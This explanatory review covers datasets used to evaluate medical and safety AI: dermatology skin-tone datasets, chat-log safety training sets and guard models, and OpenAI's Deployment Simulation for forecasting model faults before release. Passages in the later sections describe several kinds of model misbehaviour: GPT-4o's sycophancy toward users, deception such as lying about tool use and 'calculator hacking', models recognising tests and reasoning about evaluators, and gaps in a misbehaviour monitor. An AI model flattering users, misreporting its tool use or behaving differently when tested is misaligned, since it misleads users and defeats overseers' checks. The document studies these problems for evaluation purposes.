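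The gain in skin tones is less clear. Rao, writing for Google, states that SCIN has more of skin types III to VI than similar datasets from clinical sources. That is true of the self-reported skin types, with 16.4% in types V and VI. But only half of contributors reported their skin type, and dermatologists looking at the photographs put only 5.8% of contributions in those two types. The figure for Fitzpatrick17k, an older collection from online atlases, is 10.2%. Untargeted advertising brought in few patients with the darkest skin, and Ward and colleagues suggest targeted recruitment to reach them.

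Skin tone labels also depended on who assigned them. On a separate ten-shade scale, labellers in the United States put 4% of contributions in the lightest shade, while labellers in India put 10% of the same contributions there. The choice of labellers can therefore change the measured gap between skin tones.

### Broad coverage and certain labels

DDI covers a narrow range of cases with reliable labels, while SCIN covers a much wider range with labels that are often one doctor's opinion of a photograph. The difference in label quality can matter a lot. By majority vote, the dermatologists tested on DDI would have labelled 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as benign. A model trained on those labels would learn to classify such cancers as benign, even though the dataset included patients with dark skin, and a test with the same kind of labels would count those answers as correct.

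Uncertain labels are less of a problem for many of SCIN's conditions, because dermatologists can often recognise a common rash from a picture and a biopsy would be hard to justify. But SCIN is close to useless for testing cancer detection, because malignant tumours make up only 0.85% of the classified contributions, or about 24 cases, and the researchers confirmed none of them by biopsy.

However, requiring a biopsy reduces coverage. DDI contains only lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to remove, so it leaves out most rashes and any cancer that every doctor overlooked. Dermatologists also mark lesions for biopsy with purple ink, which can appear in the photographs but would not be in a photo someone took of a mole at home. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that models treated this ink as a sign of cancer.

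### Whether the gap persists in 2025 and 2026

Recent results clearly show that unfamiliar diseases are still a problem, but the evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on DDI and SCIN, leaving the models unchanged and training a simple classifier on each one's output. A model trained on cancer archives had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on familiar cancer images but only 0.21 on SCIN's seven condition categories, where guessing would give 0.14. Two models trained on a wider range of skin images, DermLIP and MONET, fell from 0.52 to 0.36 and 0.34. With only ten labelled SCIN examples per category, DermLIP reached 0.41 and the cancer model 0.19, so a few new examples helped only a model that had already learned useful features.

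On DDI, the four models' balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between their best and worst skin-tone groups. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3, a general image model, did worst on the darkest. Each of the three groups had only 55 to 77 test images, so even a model that was equally accurate on all skin tones would show a difference of roughly 0.12 between its best and worst groups by chance. The experiment therefore neither establishes a gap nor rules one out, and Kunwor and colleagues call the skin-tone test underpowered.

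A 2025 study from Google, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, also linked its model's errors to the type of condition rather than to demographics. On one set of images, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data. In contrast, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that the average AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin.

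Developers' own tests also disagree. *DermINO* (2025) reports that its model's accuracy was stable across all six skin types on Fitzpatrick17k. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two competitors of its own model did worst on type VI in the same collection, where MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1% and LLaVA-Med scored 9.8%. Fitzpatrick17k has no biopsy confirmation, so some of its cancer labels may be wrong.

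General-purpose chatbots may have a smaller gap between light and dark skin. *Visual concept ranking* reports similar results on both for ChatGPT-4o when it received no example images. In *Fitzpatrick skin type prompting does not improve diagnostic accuracy* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 656 DDI photographs with the correct skin type, a wrong one or none. Including the correct type did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

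Newer models have improved on older ones for uncommon lesions. The ASCO Post's *Expert dermatologists outperform AI foundation models in real world skin cancer diagnosis* describes a test that deliberately included such lesions. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports that PanDerm, a model for skin images, chose the correct category out of nine in 72.2% of cases, compared with 56.7% for an older network and 74.2% for doctors with more than ten years' experience. When the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, the AI correctly identified more benign lesions, while the doctors accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers.

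Larger confirmed datasets would help most with the question of skin tone. Stanford University has released DDI-2, with 665 biopsy-confirmed photographs of Asian patients, whom the original DDI left out, but this adds little for the darkest skin. If a model finds about 70% of cancers in both of DDI's matched groups, the difference has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a test on DDI would probably not detect a model that misses an extra one in ten cancers on dark skin. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 650 cancers in each group.

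## Chat logs: safety training sets built from real users' conversations

Unlike contributors to SCIN, who took photographs at researchers' request, people write to chatbots for their own reasons, and few of their messages are useful for safety training. Developers have to find the useful ones, label them and protect the people who wrote them. They use much of the resulting data to train *guard models*, classifiers that label prompts and replies as harmful or harmless. If a guard model misses a harmful prompt, the chatbot may help someone hurt themselves or others, and if it flags a harmless one, the chatbot may refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous.

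### OpenAI's 2022 loop for finding rare prompts

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its Moderation API, which scores text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. Public datasets were a poor match for *production traffic*, the requests that users send to a deployed system. The public texts were usually short and often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, while production requests were much longer. One version of the classifier gave high hate scores to any text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

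Harmful prompts were also rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so labellers would have had to read about 2.5 million random prompts to find 1,000 examples. The team therefore used *active learning*, which uses the current model to help choose what people label next. Software drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal details and scored each text with the latest classifier. It then selected some texts for labelling at random, some for their high scores, and some because their scores were closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After people had labelled these texts, the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

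Only the random selection can find the high-confidence errors that Attenberg and colleagues warned about, and it will rarely find them in an uncommon category.

Overall agreement with an auditor was a poor check on the labels, because most texts are harmless and a labeller who marked everything safe would agree about 97% of the time. For each category, the auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be harmful. The team also trained separate models on two halves of the data and used each to score the other half. They audited some of the cases where a model disagreed with the label, and if more than 30% of these turned out to be labelling mistakes, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

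One experiment compared active learning with random selection. The researchers started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 in production traffic. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the texts chosen by active learning (about 37 per 2,000) and 0.09% of those chosen at random (about 2 per 2,000). The classifier also improved more in every category with active learning than with random selection.

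A second experiment tested what production data added. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a classifier finds more of the harmful texts with fewer false alarms.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Graphic violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 | 0.698 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic ones | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 | 0.726 |
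| The same, plus 60,000 from production | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 | 0.943 |

The synthetic examples partly control for the amount of training data. Adding 69,000 of them barely changed the self-harm score, while adding 60,000 production examples raised it sevenfold. Even unlabelled production text helped. The self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281 when the researchers trained the classifier on the public examples and used 100,000 unlabelled requests to make it represent public and production text similarly.

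OpenAI made these measurements itself, on about 5,500 texts from production traffic. If those texts were a random sample, they would include only two to five cases of self-harm, too few for a reliable score. Outsiders can't check the measurements because OpenAI withheld its production test data for privacy and legal reasons.

### WildChat: a million conversations from volunteers

Researchers outside the large companies have little access to production traffic. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) obtained conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT on their own website. Users did not need an account, but before chatting they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm their consent a second time. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

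Software then removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details in at least ten languages. The researchers replaced each IP address with a *hash*, a code that is always the same for a given address but does not show the address itself.

Zhao and colleagues looked for toxic messages with two classifiers, OpenAI's Moderation API and an open tool called Detoxify. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' turns and the Moderation API flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked examples that only one tool had flagged, they found that most were toxic. A developer who trained a guard model on one tool's labels would therefore teach it that many turns flagged by the other were harmless.

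The flagged turns also cover few kinds of harm. Of those that the Moderation API flagged, 88.5% were sexual. Many are also repetitive, because some users copied *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions) from social media. One such prompt appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users. WildChat's users are probably not typical, since people may have particular reasons for wanting anonymous access without an account. The Moderation API flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat but 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real conversations.

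### Estimating how many toxic turns both tools missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, works with two classifiers. The Moderation API flagged 3.73 / 8.12, or 46%, of the turns that Detoxify had flagged. If it catches 46% of all toxic turns, then the 6.05% it flagged is 46% of the total:

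total = 8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%

At least one tool flagged 10.46% of turns, so on this estimate both missed another 2.7%, about a fifth of all the toxic turns.

The estimate assumes that the tools miss toxic turns independently and raise no false alarms. It is too low when both tend to miss the same turns, as they may with slang, disguised requests or uncommon languages. Toxic turns that neither tool can detect do not affect the calculation at all. If they made up a further 5% of the total, the estimate would still be 13%, but the true figure would be 18%.

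False alarms by a single tool make the estimate too high, because they add flagged turns without adding to the overlap. If a quarter of the turns flagged by only one tool were harmless, the corrected figures would be about 7.0% for Detoxify and 5.5% for the Moderation API, and the estimate would fall to 10.3%. A share of a quarter is consistent with the manual check, which found only that "most" of these flags were correct.

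The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 13%. People could test the estimate by reading a random sample of the turns that neither tool flagged. If the estimate is right, about 30 in every 1,000 of those turns would be toxic.

### What WildGuard's training set contains

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, published a guard model together with its training data, which many makers of guard models keep private. The model judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Its training set has 86,759 items:

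| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic adversarial prompts, some with replies | 40,356 | 46.5% |
| Synthetic direct prompts, some with replies | 31,523 | 36.3% |
| GPT-4's examples of replies that are hard to classify | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Prompts from existing annotator-written datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Prompts from real users | 1,888 | 2.2% |

An adversarial prompt hides its purpose behind a story, a role or some other framing. The researchers generated these prompts by taking such tactics from real conversations and applying them to synthetic requests, so real users also indirectly influenced the largest source.

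Many of the synthetic prompts are *benign lookalikes*, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "smash" a ball in tennis. Without them, a guard model could learn to flag violent words wherever they appear. The researchers also put harmless requests into adversarial framing so that the model would not treat every elaborate story as an attack.

GPT-4 labelled most of the synthetic data. On 500 audited items, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 92% of the time on harmful prompts, 82% on harmful replies and 95% on refusals. Some disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared WildGuard's labels with those produced under other safety policies and found that they differed mostly on harmless requests that look harmful, borderline requests, and replies that refuse and then comply.

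The real-user prompts came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Moderation API labelled 944 of them harmful and 944 benign, so any harmful prompts it missed could have ended up among the benign ones.

### Removing one source at a time

Rao and colleagues measured each source's contribution by retraining the model without that source. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a model scores well only if both are high.

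| Training data | ToxicChat (real users) | HarmBench | Aegis | WildGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 70.8 | 98.9 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Without synthetic adversarial | 71.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Without synthetic direct | 75.3 | 79.3 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| Without real-user prompts | 60.5 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| Without annotator-written | 71.5 | 99.4 | 79.4 | 86.8 |

Removing the real-user prompts, which made up 2.2% of WildGuard's training data, lowered the score on ToxicChat, a test of real users' requests, by 10.3 points. The removal made almost no difference on WildGuard's own test, so researchers who used only that test would have concluded that the real prompts were useless. Removing about 40,000 synthetic adversarial items caused no similar drop on ToxicChat, and removing the synthetic direct prompts even raised the score. The real prompts' value therefore can't come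 from their number.

This is the most direct evidence here that a small amount of real-user data can add something synthetic data lacks, but it rests mainly on one test set, ToxicChat, which has 362 harmful prompts. ToxicChat comes from a chatbot demonstration run by LMSYS, which also collected some of the training prompts, so the real-user data may have helped partly because it came from similar users. A test on another company's traffic would show whether the benefit carries over.

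The synthetic data still helped against attacks. In a test with 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts, adding WildGuard to a chatbot reduced the share that succeeded from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from zero to one. But the same method generated the test prompts and much of the training data, so new kinds of attack may succeed more often.

### Guard models on benchmarks and on real traffic in 2025 and 2026

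Later work suggests that good benchmark scores require little data. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien trained a Llama model to explain its judgement before classifying a conversation. Its average F1 was 0.774 before training, 0.828 after training on 500 WildGuard examples, 0.842 with 5,000 and 0.841 with the full set. Small models can also score well. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) has only 0.3 billion parameters but came within 1.7 points of the best average score for prompts.

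These averages can hide poor results. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3's F1 ranges from 54.0 to 99.5 depending on the benchmark. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard with the best accuracy on public prompts scored 91.0% on those prompts but 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. The new prompts were also less explicit, so they were probably harder.

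False alarm rates vary widely as well. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guard trained on WildGuard's data flagged 4.8% of the XSTest prompts that look harmful but aren't. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its own guard flagged 9.8% of harmless benchmark content, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard.

At the same error rates, a larger share of a guard's flags are false alarms in real traffic, where most prompts are harmless, than on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found that PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. On an evenly split benchmark, those rates give an F1 of about 91%. In OpenAI's random sample from 2022, only about 3.4% of texts were harmful. In a million such texts,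 the guard would correctly flag about 30,700 and wrongly flag about 88,000, and its F1 would be about 40%.

The false-alarm rate may be much lower on ordinary questions than on TRACE, since benchmarks often include difficult harmless prompts. But the example shows why a benchmark F1 score does not predict performance in use. According to *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), developers who deploy a guard fix a small false-alarm rate and measure how many harmful prompts the guard catches at that rate. To compare guards on real traffic, researchers would need that measurement on the same random sample of real conversations, with people labelling both flagged and unflagged messages. Benchmark tables do not provide this measurement, and ToxicChat, which many of these studies include, is only a partial substitute because its prompts date from the time of the early chatbots.

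### OpenAI's work on mental health crises

Some of the most serious conversations come from users in distress and involve no attack. A guard model may not flag what these users say, and a refusal could leave them without help. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some of these conversations to its reasoning models and consult a network of more than 90 physicians, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

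On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and later that month it published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had written ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to the kinds of sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies, and used them to train and evaluate its models.

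| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
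| Automated test score, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

All of these are OpenAI's figures. The reductions in real traffic are the most relevant, but OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. A 65% fall could mean that undesired replies dropped from 20% to 7% of these conversations or from 2% to 0.7%. The clinicians' comparison used an older model as its baseline, so the two sets of reductions can't be compared directly.

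The automated scores rose most, partly because OpenAI chose test cases that existing models had handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this selection and states that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The higher scores are good evidence that the update repaired known failures. Scores on two older self-harm tests rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%.

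Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so this would be moderate agreement. If only a fifth were undesirable, guessing in those proportions would produce 68% agreement. It is hard to judge how reliable the ratings are without knowing the share of undesirable replies. A model trained on one clinician's view of a good reply may also do badly in another's view.

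### Why rare crises are hard to count

OpenAI calls its prevalence figures initial estimates that may change substantially. Suppose its estimate of 0.01% is right, so that 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of other messages would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so counting every flagged message would give about 11 times the true number.

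Developers can subtract the expected false alarms from the number of flagged messages, but they have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If they believed it was 0.11% when it was actually 0.10%, they would subtract 1,100 from 1,090 and conclude there were no real cases. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more people. To find out how many it misses, developers must search the unflagged messages, where real cases are even rarer. Checking messages at random is more reliable but slow, since 100,000 messages would contain only about ten cases.

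Some risks can also become apparent only across several messages or conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the example of a request that seems ordinary without the earlier signs of distress. A dataset that labels each message separately would mark such a request as safe. OpenAI reports that its changes improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate for either figure.

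### Privacy and consent

The conversations most useful for safety training are often those users would least want a stranger to read. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may not expect a labeller to read the message or a company to train on it. Even an explicit agreement like WildChat's covers only the user, but a conversation may also contain details about a partner, a patient or a colleague.

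Removing names does not fully solve this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that hashed addresses and browser information could let researchers link conversations from the same user. *RAW* (2026) studied how users react to refusals by matching refused prompts with similar ones in the logs. In its largest groups of risky WildChat prompts, both prompts came from the same hashed address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. The study did not try to identify anyone, but linked conversations can together reveal who a user is even when no single conversation would.

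Developers say they limit what they collect and who sees it. OpenAI's 2022 team masked personal details before labelling and kept its production test set private. OpenAI says its more recent "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another, are narrow in scope, kept for a limited time and used only for serious safety concerns. It does not say how long it keeps them. Keeping data private protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims.

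Asking for consent, as WildChat did, makes publication easier to justify but changes who takes part. People in a crisis may be especially unwilling to have their conversations published, so a dataset of volunteers probably covers their conversations poorly.

Developers could intrude less on users by labelling fewer conversations, since WildGuard gained a lot from only 1,888 real prompts. But software would still have to search many more conversations to find the ones worth labelling, as it did in OpenAI's 2022 experiment.

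## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: real traffic compared with selected test prompts

Developers can also use chat logs to test a new model before they release it. OpenAI's usual tests missed a serious fault in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

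The update had generally done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small number of users who tried it before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor guide to this fault, since people may well like a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI believes users' ratings also helped cause the problem. It had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training signals, and such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

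OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The fault became clear within about two days of the model entering general use.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for testing a new model on real conversations before the public can use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

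1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of fault that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model uses to detect each one, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
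5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the earlier turns come from a conversation with the older model. The method can therefore miss faults that the new model would develop gradually over many turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

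Deployment Simulation is an evaluation method, not a training method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the results have revealed blind spots in other tests and helped to "inform mitigations and deployment decisions". The paper does not say whether OpenAI trains on the faulty replies. If it does, OpenAI can still test the next model on fresh conversations, which the makers of a fixed benchmark can't do. But it would also have to check the graders, because a model trained on their grades might learn to score well without behaving better.

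### 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of fault

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, taken from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

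The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats in ChatGPT, enterprise customers and conversations with attached files. A random sample of the remaining traffic gives good coverage of it by frequency, but people may prefer temporary chats for the subjects that matter most for safety.

OpenAI measured its own models with its own graders on data that outsiders can't inspect. Press reports such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describe the results but do not check them.

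The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but their analyses of earlier models were retrospective. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

### Predicting whether a fault becomes more common

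The main comparison is with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses for launch decisions. These prompts also come from real users, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had handled them badly. The comparison therefore tests whether a representative sample of prompts predicts a model's behaviour in use better than a set of prompts known to cause problems.

Nine kinds of harmful content appear in both tests, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The table shows how often each test correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall.

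| Change in the real rate | Deployment Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

For small changes, neither test did much better than chance. For large ones, the two tests gave different results in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those cases concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no direction of change and the researchers counted a miss. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks from five cases to two, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the Challenging Prompts.

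The results for help with violent crime show how selected prompts can give a misleading picture of real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted a fall, from 26.1 to 14.3. The two rates can move in opposite directions because a new model can do worse on prompts that earlier models failed on while improving on ordinary prompts, which are far more common.

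A single type of prompt can also distort the score on a selected set. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, the pass rate for hate fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. After investigating, OpenAI attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, a task its policies allow.

### Measuring errors in the predicted rates

A developer also needs to know how common a fault will be. Williams and colleagues mostly measure a forecast's error as the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the predicted rate and r₂ is the real rate. A perfect forecast therefore has an error of 1. If a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2.

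This ratio is infinite if one of the counts is zero. The researchers therefore calculate the rate for K faults in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so zero faults in 200,000 replies gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. Predicted and real rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast that got only their order and rough size right would also have a high correlation.

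A better test compares the simulation with the simplest forecast, which is that each fault will be as common as it was with the previous model. The table shows three faults that the simulation predicted more accurately than this forecast and three that it predicted less accurately. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real | Error of simulation | Error if no change assumed |
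|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Over all 20 faults, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for the simulation and about 1.5 for assuming no change.

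The formal test gives the same answer. It scores a forecast p by how improbable it makes the observed count:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and predicting the observed rate exactly gives the lowest possible score. The simulation scored lower than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Common faults have the most influence on this average. The simulation's better predictions for lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse predictions for fabricated facts, and most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking.

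Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had the smaller error for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, and a forecast of no change can never predict one. But the comparison is biased against that forecast, because selecting faults that changed a lot selects cases in which it was wrong. Nobody knows before a release which faults those will be. OpenAI's announcement reports the simulation's advantage on large changes but doesn't mention that it had no advantage overall.

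The comparison with Challenging Prompts favours the simulation somewhat more. To convert scores on those prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content to the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent crime, which gave an estimate of 0.7 harmful replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation had the better score for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory. Three data points are also very few for fitting a line.

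### Calculator hacking: a new fault found and a rate badly underestimated

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new form of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automatic search found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release without anyone having thought of it in advance. However, this is one retrospective success, and the fault was fairly common.

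For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. These replies would show faults at the same rate as the real ones if the simulated environment were accurate, so any difference comes from the environment. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations with those in GPT-5.2's shows the effect of changes in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users,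 and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better. The GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, still describes the method as "experimental" and warns of "significant biases" in some estimates.

### How well can the search find faults nobody has listed?

A search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. Misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations they sampled, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were as many as ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be 5%.

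This calculation assumes that the search finds every new kind of fault that has at least ten examples in the sample. By the rule of three, a fault with a rate of only about 0.4 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Requiring ten examples makes the claim more cautious, but the assumption that the search would find them is largely untested.

An experiment in the GPT-5.5 system card gives some reason for doubt. It tested a similar monitor, which rates the misbehaviour of OpenAI's coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then checked how the monitor rated examples of that kind. The monitor gave a rating of at least 2 to 95% of the examples with a severity of 3, but gave a rating of 3 to fewer than half of them. Staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could detect a serious new kind of misbehaviour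 without a person reviewing it. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

### Whether models recognise the simulation as a test

A model may behave better in a test it recognises than in ordinary use. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used a monitor to look for reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator might want. The table shows results from Williams and colleagues.

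| Source of the conversation or task | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0.84% |

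GPT-5.2 misclassified 5% of the real conversations as tests, often because a user was informally testing the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. It classified simulated conversations as tests about as often, so it seems to have been unable to distinguish them from real ones. It recognised conventional tests mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

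This is strong evidence that real conversations are harder to recognise as tests than these evaluations. The comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real users, so it does not show an advantage over them. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in the simulation. When OpenAI tests a new model, the earlier replies come from an older one, and the new model might detect the difference in style.

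### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private logs, but they can apply the same method to WildChat, a collection of volunteers' conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error across the three models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. If a fault's real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means the predicted rate is about 4 or 24 per 100,000.

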